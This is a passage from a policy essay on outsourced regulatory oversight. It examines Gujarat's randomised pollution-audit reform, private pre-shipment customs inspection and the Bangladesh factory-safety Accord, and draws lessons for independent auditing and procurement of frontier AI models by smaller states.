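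Reformed plants also polluted less, with average readings in the final survey 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of old-system plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research centre the four economists are affiliated with, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. However, in the original paper, only water pollution clearly fell. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the rise of less than three percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limits. A few extremely dirty old-system plants also enlarge the average effect, which drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and their other readings were also high.

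The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from the board. The board issued a closure warning or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected about a tenth of the sampled plants.

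Gujarat's regulator was therefore weak at getting information but fairly strong at enforcement. Honest audits made it more likely to notice a breach, and it was already likely to punish the worst polluters once it caught them. In a state where penalties are rarely enforced, honest audits alone would probably have reduced pollution much less.

The reform also had no clear effect on whether plants filed an audit. In a typical year, about three in ten filed none. Some of these were exempt or had closed, but others risked a penalty.

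### Why the parts depend on each other

The experiment tested all parts of the reform together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the back-checks. The sample was too small to test each one separately.

Accuracy pay started a year after the other reforms, so there is some evidence on its separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling each season, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while the old-system plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but it is weaker evidence than the main results because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks matter, since audit firms under the old system reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a surprise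 back-check.

A simple model shows why the parts may need each other. An auditor that cares only about money reports truthfully when

k × F > B

where k is the chance that somebody catches a false report, F is what the auditor loses if caught, and B is what a clean report is worth to the auditor. Suppose that under the old system B is $1,200. This consists of a $400 fee that the client would withhold after a bad report, $600 of future work that comes from a reputation for leniency, and a $200 bribe. The table adds the parts of the reform one at a time.

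| Invented figures | Value of a clean report (B) | Chance of being caught (k) | Loss if caught (F) | Expected loss (k × F) | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | $1,200 | 1% | $1,500 | $15 | No |
| Add random assignment | $600 | 1% | $1,500 | $15 | No |
| Add fixed pay from a central pool | $200 | 1% | $1,500 | $15 | No |
| Add back-checks | $200 | 20% | $1,500 | $300 | Yes |
| Add pay for accuracy | $200 | 20% | $2,000 | $400 | Yes |

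Random assignment removes the $600, because auditors no longer win clients by being lenient. Central payment removes the $400, because the client no longer controls the fee and cannot withhold it. The bribe remains until back-checks make it too risky. Paying auditors for accuracy then raises the bribe a plant would have to offer from $300 to $400.

Back-checks alone would not be enough under the old hiring system, because even a 20% chance of losing $2,000 is an expected loss of only $400, far less than the $1,200 an auditor gains from a clean report. Banning fees that depend on the findings, as California and Illinois do, would remove $400 from B but leave the $600 from future work.

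The higher fee may also raise F, because a well-paid auditor has more to lose, but the model leaves this effect out. Duflo and colleagues think the effect was probably small, because honest work used up most of the extra money.

### Whether more inspections would have been enough

A regulator could try to avoid the problem of private auditors by sending its own inspectors more often. The same four economists tested this in Gujarat at the same time, doubling the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and requiring the board to assign the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

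The extra visits were assigned at random, so most of them missed the worst polluters, and they found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board targeted itself. When the board chose, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Some of these might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Using a model fitted to the experimental data, the researchers estimated that inspections targeted by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

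Assigning auditors at random helped in one study because it stops plants from picking a lenient one. Random inspections did worse in the other study because they ignore what officials know about the likely offenders, so a regulator with few inspectors should probably keep control over where they go. Even so, the researchers found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring, which honest audits could provide, would reduce emissions.

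### From the experiment to national rules

The board adopted new audit guidelines in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, these require random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Each plant pays a fixed amount, so the system doesn't need the outside funding that the experiment relied on.

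The researchers estimated the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects could fade after two years if, for example, back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since included random assignment in national rules for environmental auditors. The rules also bar auditors from having financial ties to projects they audit, and let the government ban auditors who falsify data. But they leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines, so they do not yet guarantee that auditors' pay is independent of the companies they audit. Two provisions also mention audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company under audit. If companies can use these provisions to pick their own auditors,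 the old conflict of interest could return. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, argues more broadly that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### How much would transfer to AI audits

Proposals for AI auditing already contain parts of the Gujarat package. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends payment models that don't make auditors directly dependent on the audited company for money, and calls for the change before the industry grows much larger.

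However, random assignment needs a large enough supply of auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants. Few people can audit a frontier developer, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding experts with conflicts of interest could leave too few. If only three firms qualified, a developer would meet each one often even under random assignment, which would make a secret deal easier to maintain. Auditors would also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

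Gujarat's reform also relied on cheap re-measurement. For a model hosted abroad, only some claims can be rechecked this way. If an auditor reports that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, a second team with an ordinary account can try similar requests. A different result might not mean that the auditor lied, because the developer could have updated the model or the two teams could have used different prompts. Back-checkers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors and compared the results with a numerical limit. An AI audit would need a fixed version of the model and an agreed test to come close to this.

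Other claims concern things users cannot see, such as the company's internal security, training records, incident logs and unreleased models. To check these, a back-checker would need the same inspection access as the original auditor. India's national rules give government-assigned auditors the right to enter a site and take samples, but a small country cannot grant such a right over a data centre in another state. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) points out that private auditors appointed by a public body may get less access to evidence than the body itself. If the public body has no access either, appointing an auditor does not solve the problem.

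The power to close a plant transfers even less well to frontier AI. Cutting off a factory's electricity stops all its production, including goods for customers elsewhere, whereas blocking a foreign model costs the developer only its local revenue. A state could also penalise local banks or hospitals for using a model that had failed an audit, but this would affect the developer only through lost sales.

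Open-weight models are easier to re-test, because a laboratory can repeat a test on a fixed copy, but harder to shut down, because the government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Whether or not a model's weights are open, a weak state that finds a false audit report may achieve more by giving the evidence to a regulator in a larger market, or to the body that licensed the auditor, than by threatening the developer.

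## Private customs inspection

In pre-shipment inspection, a government whose customs service is weak or corrupt hires a foreign company to check the value and type of imported goods before they leave the exporting country. The company works for the government, unlike Gujarat's auditors, who worked for the factories they checked. The state's customs officers still collect the duty when the goods arrive. Indonesia started the first programme in 1985 with Société Générale de Surveillance (SGS), a Geneva firm, and 50 countries had tried one by the end of 2000. SGS and three other European firms, including Bureau Veritas, carried out most of the inspections.

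In 1990, import duties supplied on average 23% of central government revenue in developing countries. Importers can evade these duties by declaring too low a value, known as underinvoicing, or by declaring goods as a type with a lower tariff. Customs officers may accept a bribe to overlook this, or hold up an honest importer's goods until he pays one.

### One shipment from order to duty

Suppose a trader orders $50,000 worth of television sets, on which his country charges 20% duty. The economist Dean Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, describes what usually happens next:

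1. The trader tells the inspection firm's local office about the order.
2. The firm sends an agent in the exporting country to examine the goods at the seller's premises or the port of departure.
3. The firm assesses the quantity, value and tariff class of the goods and sends its assessment to the importing government. Under many contracts it also seals the container.
4. When the goods arrive, customs officers decide how much duty to charge and collect it.
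5. The government can compare that amount with the duty implied by the firm's report, and investigate any gap.

If the trader declares the sets at $30,000, he pays $6,000 in duty instead of $10,000. After a $1,000 bribe to the customs officer, he is still $3,000 better off. The inspection report gives the finance ministry, which usually supervises the contract, evidence against both men, but the inspection firm has no power to punish either. If nobody at the ministry compares the report with the declaration, the government collects only $6,000 and has paid for the inspection as well.

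The fee is typically about 1% of the goods' value, so $500 here, with a minimum of around $250 per shipment. The government pays it in most programmes and the importer in some. Yang estimates that the firms earned about $500 million a year from this work in the 1990s.

### The effect on revenue across countries

Yang found that import duties rose by 15% to 30% in the first five years of an inspection programme. He studied 104 developing countries from 1980 to 2000, 19 of which had data from both before and after inspection began. The countries that hired inspectors were poorer and more corrupt than other developing countries, so comparing their revenues directly would be misleading. He therefore measured how far duties in the 19 countries departed from their own earlier trends, after allowing for changes that affected all countries in the same year.

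Countries were more likely to hire inspectors the year after a new finance minister took office, and a new minister might bring in other reforms too. Yang looked for signs of such reforms and found that revenue from other taxes and average tariff rates hardly changed when inspection began. He also compared years with and without inspection under the same national leader, finance minister and head of customs, and the early effect was no smaller.

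Fraud seems to have fallen as well. In nine countries with suitable trade data, the imports that customs recorded rose by about 7% relative to what trading partners reported sending. This is weaker evidence than Gujarat's randomised experiment, because governments chose when to start and may have reformed customs in other ways at the same time. Revenue rose further after the fifth year, but Yang considers that result speculative, partly because other taxes began to rise around then.

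Using the lowest of his estimates, Yang calculates that a typical government paid 90 cents in fees for every $100 of imports and collected an extra $2.29 in duty, about two and a half times the fee. However, he assumes that duties started at about 15% of the value of imports. If they started at 5%, the same proportional increase would bring in about 75 cents, less than the fee.

An average can also hide failures in individual countries. *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, 2003) looks at Argentina, Indonesia and the Philippines separately. In its model of collusion between importers and customs officers, inspection can either reduce fraud or increase it. Fraud could rise if, for example, customs officers did fewer checks of their own and nobody used the inspection firm's reports. The 2003 working paper found that inspection reduced fraud in the Philippines,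 increased it in Argentina and had no significant effect in Indonesia. The journal version reports that underinvoicing rose in Indonesia too. The Indonesian result deserves less weight than the other two because it changed between versions.

### How Philippine importers avoided inspection

The Philippines at first inspected only some of its imports. From November 1989 to February 1992, the programme covered goods from nine Asian economies, including Japan, Hong Kong and South Korea. Shipments with a declared value below $5,000 were exempt, so some importers split large orders into small ones. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November. In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) compared imports from the nine economies with imports from elsewhere, which did not need inspection during this period, to study what importers did when inspection became harder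 to avoid.

The stricter rule stopped some of the splitting. Shipments worth between $500 and $5,000 fell from 5.1% to 3.7% of imports from the nine economies but stayed at 1.9% of imports from elsewhere. But more goods arrived through export processing zones, where approved factories could import materials without paying duty or having them inspected. The zones' share of imports from the nine economies rose from 4.9% to 9.1%, compared with a rise from 5.2% to 5.7% for other imports.

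Some of this shift may have been legal, because a factory that moved into a zone no longer owed duty on its materials. Local informants also told Yang that some goods leaked from the zones into the domestic market. He could not rule out that total duty avoidance was unchanged. He estimates that the change cost the government a net $36.8 million over fifteen months. The government gained $24.6 million in extra duty and avoided fees, but spent $28.0 million on additional inspections and lost $33.3 million in duty on goods that moved to the zones.

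Yang's model explains why stricter checks can fail in this way. An importer who evades duty by a particular method gains

T × s − g × s² − F

where T is the duty he owes, s is the share of it he evades, g reflects how quickly the costs of hiding the fraud rise as he evades more, and F is the fixed cost of setting up the method. He does best by evading a share of T/2g, which gains him T²/4g − F. The table uses invented numbers. Splitting shipments has no fixed cost, and stricter checks raise its g from $100,000 to $200,000. Using a zone costs $20,000 to set up and has a g of $62,500.

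| Invented figures | Small importer, owes $40,000 | Large importer, owes $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from splitting shipments before stricter checks | $4,000 | $25,000 |
| Gain from splitting shipments after stricter checks | $2,000 | $12,500 |
| Gain from using a zone | –$13,600 | $20,000 |
| Best method after stricter checks | Splitting shipments | Using a zone |
| Share of duty evaded before stricter checks | 20% | 50% |
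| Share of duty evaded after stricter checks | 10% | 80% |

The small importer evades less, as the government intended. The large importer switches to the zone and evades more than before, because evasion is cheaper there once he has paid the setup cost. The Philippine data fit this pattern, since the shift to the zones was larger for products with high tariffs or large import volumes.

### Why the results differ

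Part of the explanation is that the Philippine programme covered less than half of the country's imports at the time, while most programmes whose coverage is known inspected 80% to 90%. Philippine importers therefore had more ways to avoid inspection until the government extended it to nearly all imports in March 1992. Yang's Philippine study also measures the effect of extending inspection to small shipments, so the loss he found does not mean that the whole programme lost money. The loss is also consistent with the finding that underinvoicing fell there, because an importer who sends goods to a duty-free zone has no need to understate their value.

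Governments also differed in what they did with the reports. In his cross-country study, Yang warns that some governments may have hired inspectors only because international lenders pressed them to, and that the officials who received the reports may have been corrupt or unable to use them. He did not measure which governments compared the reports with their customs records, so his average combines both groups.

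Other studies suggest that the results of private inspection depend heavily on the customs service itself. *Determinants of Customs Fraud and Corruption*, an OECD working paper on Senegal and Mali in the 1990s, found that hiring an inspection company can be effective against corruption, but only alongside internal reforms such as computerising customs procedures. Without computers, officials would have to match thousands of inspection reports to customs declarations by hand. *Committing to civil service reform*, a World Bank paper from 2001, concludes that inspection works best where customs already performs fairly well, because it makes evaders cheaper to catch. The paper also concludes that inspection would burden the budget more than it would help if it were the only remedy for corruption.

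In a randomised trial with Madagascar's customs service, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information helped curb fraud, but that corruption seemed to limit its effect. Madagascar also had an outside organisation assign customs inspectors to shipments at random, much as Gujarat's reform did with pollution auditors. According to *Corruption in Customs* (2021), this led to a new form of manipulation that revived the corruption. This manipulation cost about 3% of all taxes collected, and a small number of inspectors and brokers accounted for most of the losses.

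These findings fit Börzel's argument that a partnership needs a state able to do its part. It is less certain that the use of reports explains the contrast between Argentina and the Philippines, since the two programmes differed in other ways, including when they began.

### Objections and replies

Critics object to the cost, and exporters also object to how inspectors judge prices. Inspectors check a price against exporters' current prices for similar goods. A report by the US International Trade Commission (USITC) points out that they can therefore reject a price without evidence of wrongdoing. Yang's estimates answer the objection about cost for a typical programme of the 1990s, but not for a country with low tariffs or one that ignores the reports.

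Corruption can also affect how the contract is awarded, since a few firms compete for large fees and the government choosing among them may be no more honest than its customs service. The officials who supervise the firm can be corrupt too. People's Journal reports that President Estrada's administration cancelled the Philippines' contract with SGS because of corruption allegations against the government agency that monitored the company. An inspection firm has a reason to report honestly, because it sells its reputation for honesty to many governments and would lose business if it were caught cheating one of them, but this does not make the officials who receive its reports honest.

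The objection most relevant to regulatory capacity is that hired inspectors replace the state's skills instead of building them. *Integrity in Customs*, a guide to anti-corruption strategies for customs officials and donors, argues that governments have sometimes turned to inspection firms as a quick fix that works around the problem. Rome (2015), in *The Background Requirements and Future of the GATT WTO Preshipment Inspection Agreement*, defends the practice as an "intermediate solution" that lets developing countries take part in world trade while they build their own systems. *Another Path to Customs Reform* (2000) makes the stronger case that private firms can help the state's own auditors. Modern customs services rely more on auditing documents than on opening containers, and the firms can provide better information for those audits.

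In practice, the intermediate stage often lasted a long time. Indonesia's programme ran for twelve years and the Philippines' for almost thirteen. Cameroon began in 1988 and still appeared in *When Is Pre-Shipment Inspection Required?*, a US government list from 2012. In Yang's cross-country data, import duties after a contract ended were not measurably higher than if the country had never hired inspectors. But only a few countries had ended their programmes, and the estimate is so imprecise that the gains could have survived in full. It therefore neither supports nor disproves the idea that inspection firms leave a stronger customs service behind.

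World trade rules now restrict pre-shipment inspection. An older World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement regulated how governments and firms carried it out. The Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, forbids members to require it to determine the tariff class or customs value of goods. It also encourages them not to introduce new requirements for other kinds of pre-shipment inspection, though checks on food safety and on animal and plant health remain allowed. Developing countries can give themselves extra time to comply. A government may still pay a private firm to advise it on the value of goods after they arrive.

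### Hiring a foreign firm to evaluate AI

A government without its own testers could hire a foreign firm to evaluate the AI models that its ministries, banks and hospitals use. Of the four tasks of oversight, the firm would do the testing and provide much of the information. The state would still have to set and enforce the conditions for using a model, just as customs officers still had to collect the duty. Because the government would be paying, the firm would have less of a conflict of interest than Gujarat's auditors had.

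An AI evaluation is harder to act on than a customs report. An official can easily see that somebody has declared $50,000 worth of televisions at $30,000. It takes more expertise to decide whether a hospital should use a model that gave dangerous advice in 2% of tests. The government could reduce this problem by agreeing with the firm in advance on the tests and a pass mark, but it would need some expert advice to choose them well.

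The contract would not give the evaluator access to inspect the model either. Exporters let inspectors in because their customers could not import the goods otherwise, but a developer might give up a small market rather than allow inspection. The evaluator might therefore see no more of the model than ordinary users do.

Evasion could also be easier than it was in the Philippines. If a government evaluated only the models it bought, staff who disliked the approved model could use another through a personal account. Setting up an account takes minutes, whereas using an export processing zone required government authorisation. The rules would therefore need to cover how public employees use AI at work as well as what their ministries buy.

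Customs inspection could pay for itself by collecting more in duties, but an AI evaluation brings in no revenue, so the government or donors would have to fund it. Several countries could share the cost of testing the same model. Each country would still need an official with the authority to stop a ministry from using a model that failed.

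## The Bangladesh factory safety Accord

In Bangladesh's garment industry, private parties took on enforcement as well as inspection, whereas private customs inspectors could report fraud but had to leave enforcement to the state. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. Within three weeks, clothing brands and trade unions drew up a contract that required the brands to stop buying from factories whose owners refused to make them safe.

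The garment industry brings in four-fifths of Bangladesh's export earnings and employs more than four million people, according to Khaleej Times' *Bangladesh garment workers win 36% wage rise after weeks of protests* (2026). The state had labour laws but enforced them poorly, and IANS's *Labour reforms in Bangladesh's garment industry remain on papers* (2026) still describes enforcement as a major hurdle. Bangladesh therefore had weak capacity to regulate the industry, and its government had a reason not to close factories that produced most of the country's export earnings.

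### What the contract required

The first signatories were forty brands and retailers, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and eight Bangladeshi unions. The number of brands had reached 220 by July 2015, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by International Accord, the body that now runs the scheme. Fear for their reputations gave the brands a reason to join.

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) ran for five years and imposed duties on the brands. Factory owners did not sign it and felt its terms only through the brands' orders. A steering committee governed the programme, with up to three seats each for brands and unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. The main terms were these:

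- A chief safety inspector, independent of brands, unions and factories, directed the inspections. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.
- The inspector had to publish every report within six weeks, with the factory's repair plan if it had one.
- Brands had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines.
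- If a supplier refused, the brand had to warn it and, if that failed, stop buying from it.
- Brands had to agree prices or other terms that made the repairs affordable. They could also lend the money or pay for the work directly.
- A brand or union could bring a dispute to the committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the losing party's home country could enforce the award.

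The brands also paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each. Full inspection and repair had to cover suppliers making about 65% of each brand's volume. The rest got an initial inspection for serious dangers.

These terms cover all four tasks of oversight without a government inspector. The arbitration clause deals with the temptation to defect that Börzel identified in industry agreements. A brand that kept buying from a cheap, unsafe factory would have had lower costs than rivals that had stopped, but under the Accord the unions could take that brand to arbitration.

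### From inspection to repair or exclusion

A factory went through these steps:

1. Inspectors checked the building's structure, wiring and fire protection. If they found a severe and imminent danger, the chief inspector told the managers, workers' representatives and unions immediately.
2. Within two weeks the chief inspector sent a written report to the managers, the factory's safety committee and the brands.
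3. The report became public, and the factory started repairs. If it had to close for the work, the brands had to make it keep paying its workers for up to six months.
4. If the factory stalled, it received a notice and then a warning.
5. If it still refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it for at least 18 months, and until it had finished the repairs.

When the unions began arbitration against a brand in October 2016, one of the brand's suppliers had completed about half of its repairs. A year later, it had completed more than 90%. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) credits the arbitration claim for this progress, but many of the brand's other suppliers were still at about 50%.

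Another factory falsified tests of its building's structural strength, so the Accord told its brands to stop buying from it. The owner sued in Bangladesh, and the case affected the whole programme. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Amidst Covid-19 Crisis, Untested Industry Group Assumes Safety Responsibilities for Bangladesh Garment* (2020) reports that the Accord had excluded more than 180 factories by then. The campaign was a witness to the contract and strongly supports it.

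The threat of exclusion worked because the brands acted together. Suppose (with invented figures) that a factory makes a profit of $300,000 a year from five equally large brands and needs repairs costing $250,000. Losing one brand for 18 months would cost it $90,000, so the owner might prefer to lose that customer. Losing all five for that long would cost $450,000, so the repairs would be cheaper.

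### An arbitration from claim to settlement

On 11 October 2016, IndustriALL and UNI brought a claim against a global fashion brand. They argued that it had failed to make its suppliers fix hazards on time and failed to make the repairs affordable. According to IndustriALL, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs, and each still had at least one high-risk hazard, such as a missing fire alarm or fire door.

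The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records the proceedings that followed at The Hague. Three arbitrators formed the tribunal in February 2017. In September they ruled that they could hear the claim and that the brand's name would stay confidential. They planned a hearing for March 2018, but the parties settled that January. In June both sides told the tribunal that the brand had met the settlement terms, and the case closed on 17 July 2018, 21 months after it began. The unions had brought a similar claim against another brand in July 2016, and that case settled in December 2017.

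The first of these brands agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work in supply chains. The repair money averages at most about $13,000 per factory, which would probably cover only a small part of the cost in a building that needed sprinklers or structural work. The unions also depended on free representation from the law firm Covington & Burling.

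Because both cases settled, the tribunal never decided how much a brand must pay to make repairs "financially feasible". Keeping the names secret also spared the brands much of the bad publicity that had brought companies into the Accord. Even so, the unions got money from a foreign company for Bangladeshi factories without relying on a Bangladeshi regulator or court.

### Repairs and who counted them

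The main figures come from the programme's own inspectors, and unions, campaigners and the trade press have repeated them. In 2020 the Accord's Bangladesh operations moved to a national body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, or RSC. The Daily Observer's *RSC issues compliance certificates to 73 more BD RMG units* gives a 2023 figure, and Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) gives the latest figures.

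| Date | Factories and workers | Progress on repairs | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | More than 1,800 factories inspected, 2.5 million workers covered | 83% of hazards from the original inspections fixed | IndustriALL |
| May 2020 | No figure given | 92% of required repairs complete | Clean Clothes Campaign |
| 2023 | 1,913 factories | 534 factories had fixed all their original hazards | The Daily Observer |
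| August 2026 | 1,759 factories, 2.8 million workers | 81% average progress | Textalks |

Inspectors had identified about 118,500 hazards by January 2018 and almost 294,000 by August 2026, so the 81% figure covers many more hazards than the earlier 92% figure. The fall between them does not mean that factories became less safe.

The 92% is also less reassuring than it looks, because it counts every repair equally and factories had left many of the most difficult and expensive jobs until last. The unfinished 8% included fire alarm systems at 1,333 factories, safe emergency exits at 934 and structural repairs at 417.

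Workers also reported dangers themselves through the programme, filing 11 complaints in 2014 and 749 in 2019. Clean Clothes Campaign takes the rise as a sign of trust, which is plausible because workers could complain anonymously and the Accord protected them from retaliation. But none of these figures has a comparison group, so they cannot show how much would have improved without the Accord.

### A randomised test of enforcement by buyers

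The best causal evidence comes from a separate coalition, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh changed its labour law to require factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. The Alliance committed to enforcing this rule on its members' suppliers, and *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) measured the effect of this enforcement in a randomised trial.

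The trial covered 84 factories over ten months. Columbia Business School's *Improving Workplace Safety* reports that the Alliance began enforcement immediately in roughly half of them, chosen at random. The enforcement programme lasted six months, according to the International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards*.

Factories under enforcement complied with the law significantly more. Boudreau's shorter article, *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*, describes the resulting gain in safety indicators as small but statistically significant. Enforcement did not reduce wages, employment or labour productivity.

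Boudreau found that the effects varied widely between factories, with the biggest gains where management was already good. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Pressure from buyers can make an owner want to comply, but apparently it does not give the owner the skill to comply. The trial covered only safety committees, which cost far less than rebuilding a staircase or strengthening columns, so its results may not apply to the Accord's repairs.

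The Alliance closed after five years and passed its work to a local monitoring organisation. Its worker helpline continued, and FashionUnited's *How useful are grievance mechanisms for garment workers* reports that it received almost 520,000 calls between July 2014 and January 2026.

### Who paid for better conditions

*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) examines the combined effect of all the changes that followed the collapse, including the factory audits, a higher minimum wage and buyers' growing reluctance to let small factories do subcontracted work.

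The three economists used six national labour force surveys from 2003 to 2016. VoxEU's *The effect of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* describes how they built a comparison group, separately for men and women, from other industries that resembled the garment sector on wages, working conditions and other measures. They then compared how garment workers and this group fared after 2013.

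Sick leave and some safety measures improved, and women's wages rose at first. By 2016, however, women's wages had fallen by 20% and the share of workers with a written contract had dropped by 19 percentage points. These figures come from Evidensia's *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, which summarizes a prepublication version of the study and treats the contract result as only suggestive. Its explanation is that employers recovered the cost of better conditions, such as sick leave, by cutting the pay of women who earned more than the minimum wage.

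The study cannot separate the Accord's effects from those of the other changes, so it does not show that factory inspections lowered wages. But it gives a reason to take the affordability clause seriously. If brands demand repairs without paying more for clothes, factories may cover the cost by paying workers less, and workers are in a weak position to refuse.

### The dispute over who should run it

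In 2017 the brands and unions signed a second Accord to run from May 2018 to May 2021. It allowed an earlier handover to a national regulator only if the brands, the unions, the ILO, the government and the factory owners' association all agreed that the regulator was ready.

The excluded factory's lawsuit overtook this plan. From 30 November 2018 the Accord's Dhaka office faced a High Court order to close, which the court repeatedly suspended while the parties negotiated. In May 2019 the Accord agreed to hand over its Bangladesh operations in about a year, whether or not the successor was ready. The operations passed on 1 June 2020 to the RSC, a private council run by factory owners, brands and unions. The handover created a national body but did not strengthen the government's own inspectorate.

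Factory owners had a serious complaint about the Accord. It could cut off most of a factory's customers, yet owners and the government sat only on an advisory board. Only the brands and unions that had signed the contract could use arbitration, so an owner had to challenge an exclusion in a Bangladeshi court. Rubana Huq, then president of the owners' association, said that "monitored compliance must cease and self-monitoring must begin". In Just Style's *RMG Sustainability Council assumes operations of Bangladesh Accord*, she called the council "an unprecedented national initiative". In FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*, a Bangladeshi manufacturer credits the Accord with enforcement the industry had never seen but argues that outsiders overlook how much the factories have changed since.

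Bangladeshi institutions also had their own penalties. Apparel Views' *Agreement reached to transition Bangladesh Accord* reports that more than 80 factories lost the right to import materials duty-free because of safety breaches. Under the 2019 agreement, the owners' association would also withdraw a document that unsafe factories needed for exporting. In principle this is harsher than exclusion from the Accord, because it stops sales to every foreign buyer.

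The unions' allies doubted that an owners' association would punish its own members. Clean Clothes Campaign reports that the association withdrew the document from several factories but delayed or failed to act against many others. In exchange for this penalty, the Accord gave up its power to act against all the factories of one owner, which made exclusions easier for owners to evade. Unions also had less influence, with a third of the seats on the RSC's board compared with half of the signatories' seats on the Accord's committee. The campaign blames uncertainty about the handover for slow repairs, which went from 90% complete in May 2019 to only 92% a year later. This probably contributed, but the remaining repairs were also harder and the pandemic disrupted the industry in early 2020.

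The brands accepted the handover but kept a binding contract with the unions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh campaigners and labour activists celebrate new accord on health safety* reports that 147 brands had signed the contract's 2021 successor by December of that year. The successor preserved the brands' legal duties on prices and on dropping unsafe factories. Under the current version, the RSC inspects factories and the contract still binds the brands.

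Later assessments are mixed, and most come from bodies that run or support the programme. The International Accord's April 2026 update on Bangladesh, listed with its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026), acknowledged that hundreds of factories still had unrepaired hazards. A plan to let workers complain about wages and other matters beyond safety was on hold in February 2026, pending a gradual rollout approved by the RSC's board.

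The programme also covers only part of the industry. A fire in Mirpur, Dhaka, killed at least 16 people at a garment factory and chemical warehouse with locked exits. As far as the International Accord knew, neither supplied its brands. According to a Columbia Business School research brief on Boudreau's trial, Bangladesh needs a government able to enforce the law across the whole sector in the long term.

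### Who could take the brands' place in AI

The Accord relied on buyers that had much more bargaining power than their suppliers. The International Accord's 300 brands now buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, and they can buy elsewhere. During wage protests in late 2026, the owners' association estimated that orders worth $254 million had moved to other countries, Khaleej Times reports.

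With frontier AI, the supplier is a large foreign developer and the buyer may be a small country's health ministry. Losing the contract would barely affect the developer, but the ministry might have built its services around the model, so its threat to leave would be weak.

Joining with other buyers would help for some demands. The table compares one country with a pool of 25, using invented figures.

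| Invented figures | One country | Pool of 25 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's yearly profit from the contract | $0.6 million | $15 million |
| Chance that refusing loses it the contract | 50% | 50% |
| Expected yearly loss from refusing | $0.3 million | $7.5 million |
| Would it accept a yearly audit costing $3 million? | No | Yes |
| Would it delay a model's release at a cost of $500 million? | No | No |

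A pool of this size could plausibly get an audit, prompt notice of incidents or a fixed version of a model for testing, but it could not make the developer withhold a dangerous model from the rest of the world.

Development banks could organise such a pool through their loans. A bank that pays for digital public services could require borrowers to buy only from developers that accept independent checks. The bank has lawyers and procurement staff that a small ministry lacks, and one rule could cover many borrowers. But a government that disliked the rule could pay for the model from its own budget. AI models are also sold inside other products, such as accounting or medical software, so the rule would have to apply to resellers too.

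Donors would have influence where they paid for access, because they could stop paying, but much less where a developer provided it for free. A donor government might also hesitate to penalise a leading company based in its own country.

A joint purchasing body would come closest to the brands' position, and UN agencies already buy approved medicines for poorer countries. Before it could threaten to leave a developer, the body would need a usable alternative, either another developer's model or an open-weight model it could run itself. It would also have to stop its members from making side deals. The Accord did this through arbitration, but governments might not agree to let other members take them to a tribunal. Each government could instead pay a deposit, which it would lose if it bought from an excluded developer.

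Such commitments can also lapse when they come up for renewal. The fashion company Hugo Boss left the Accord's sister agreement in Pakistan at its January 2026 renewal. Textalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026) reports that the company agreed to return after pressure from unions. A government that left a purchasing pool might not face similar pressure.

The reversal of roles makes the arrangement easier to defend in one respect. Bangladesh's government had no vote on the Accord's steering committee because the buyers were foreign companies. In an AI purchasing pool, the weaker states would be the buyers, so they could hold the votes themselves, unless the banks or donors paying for it insisted on making the decisions.

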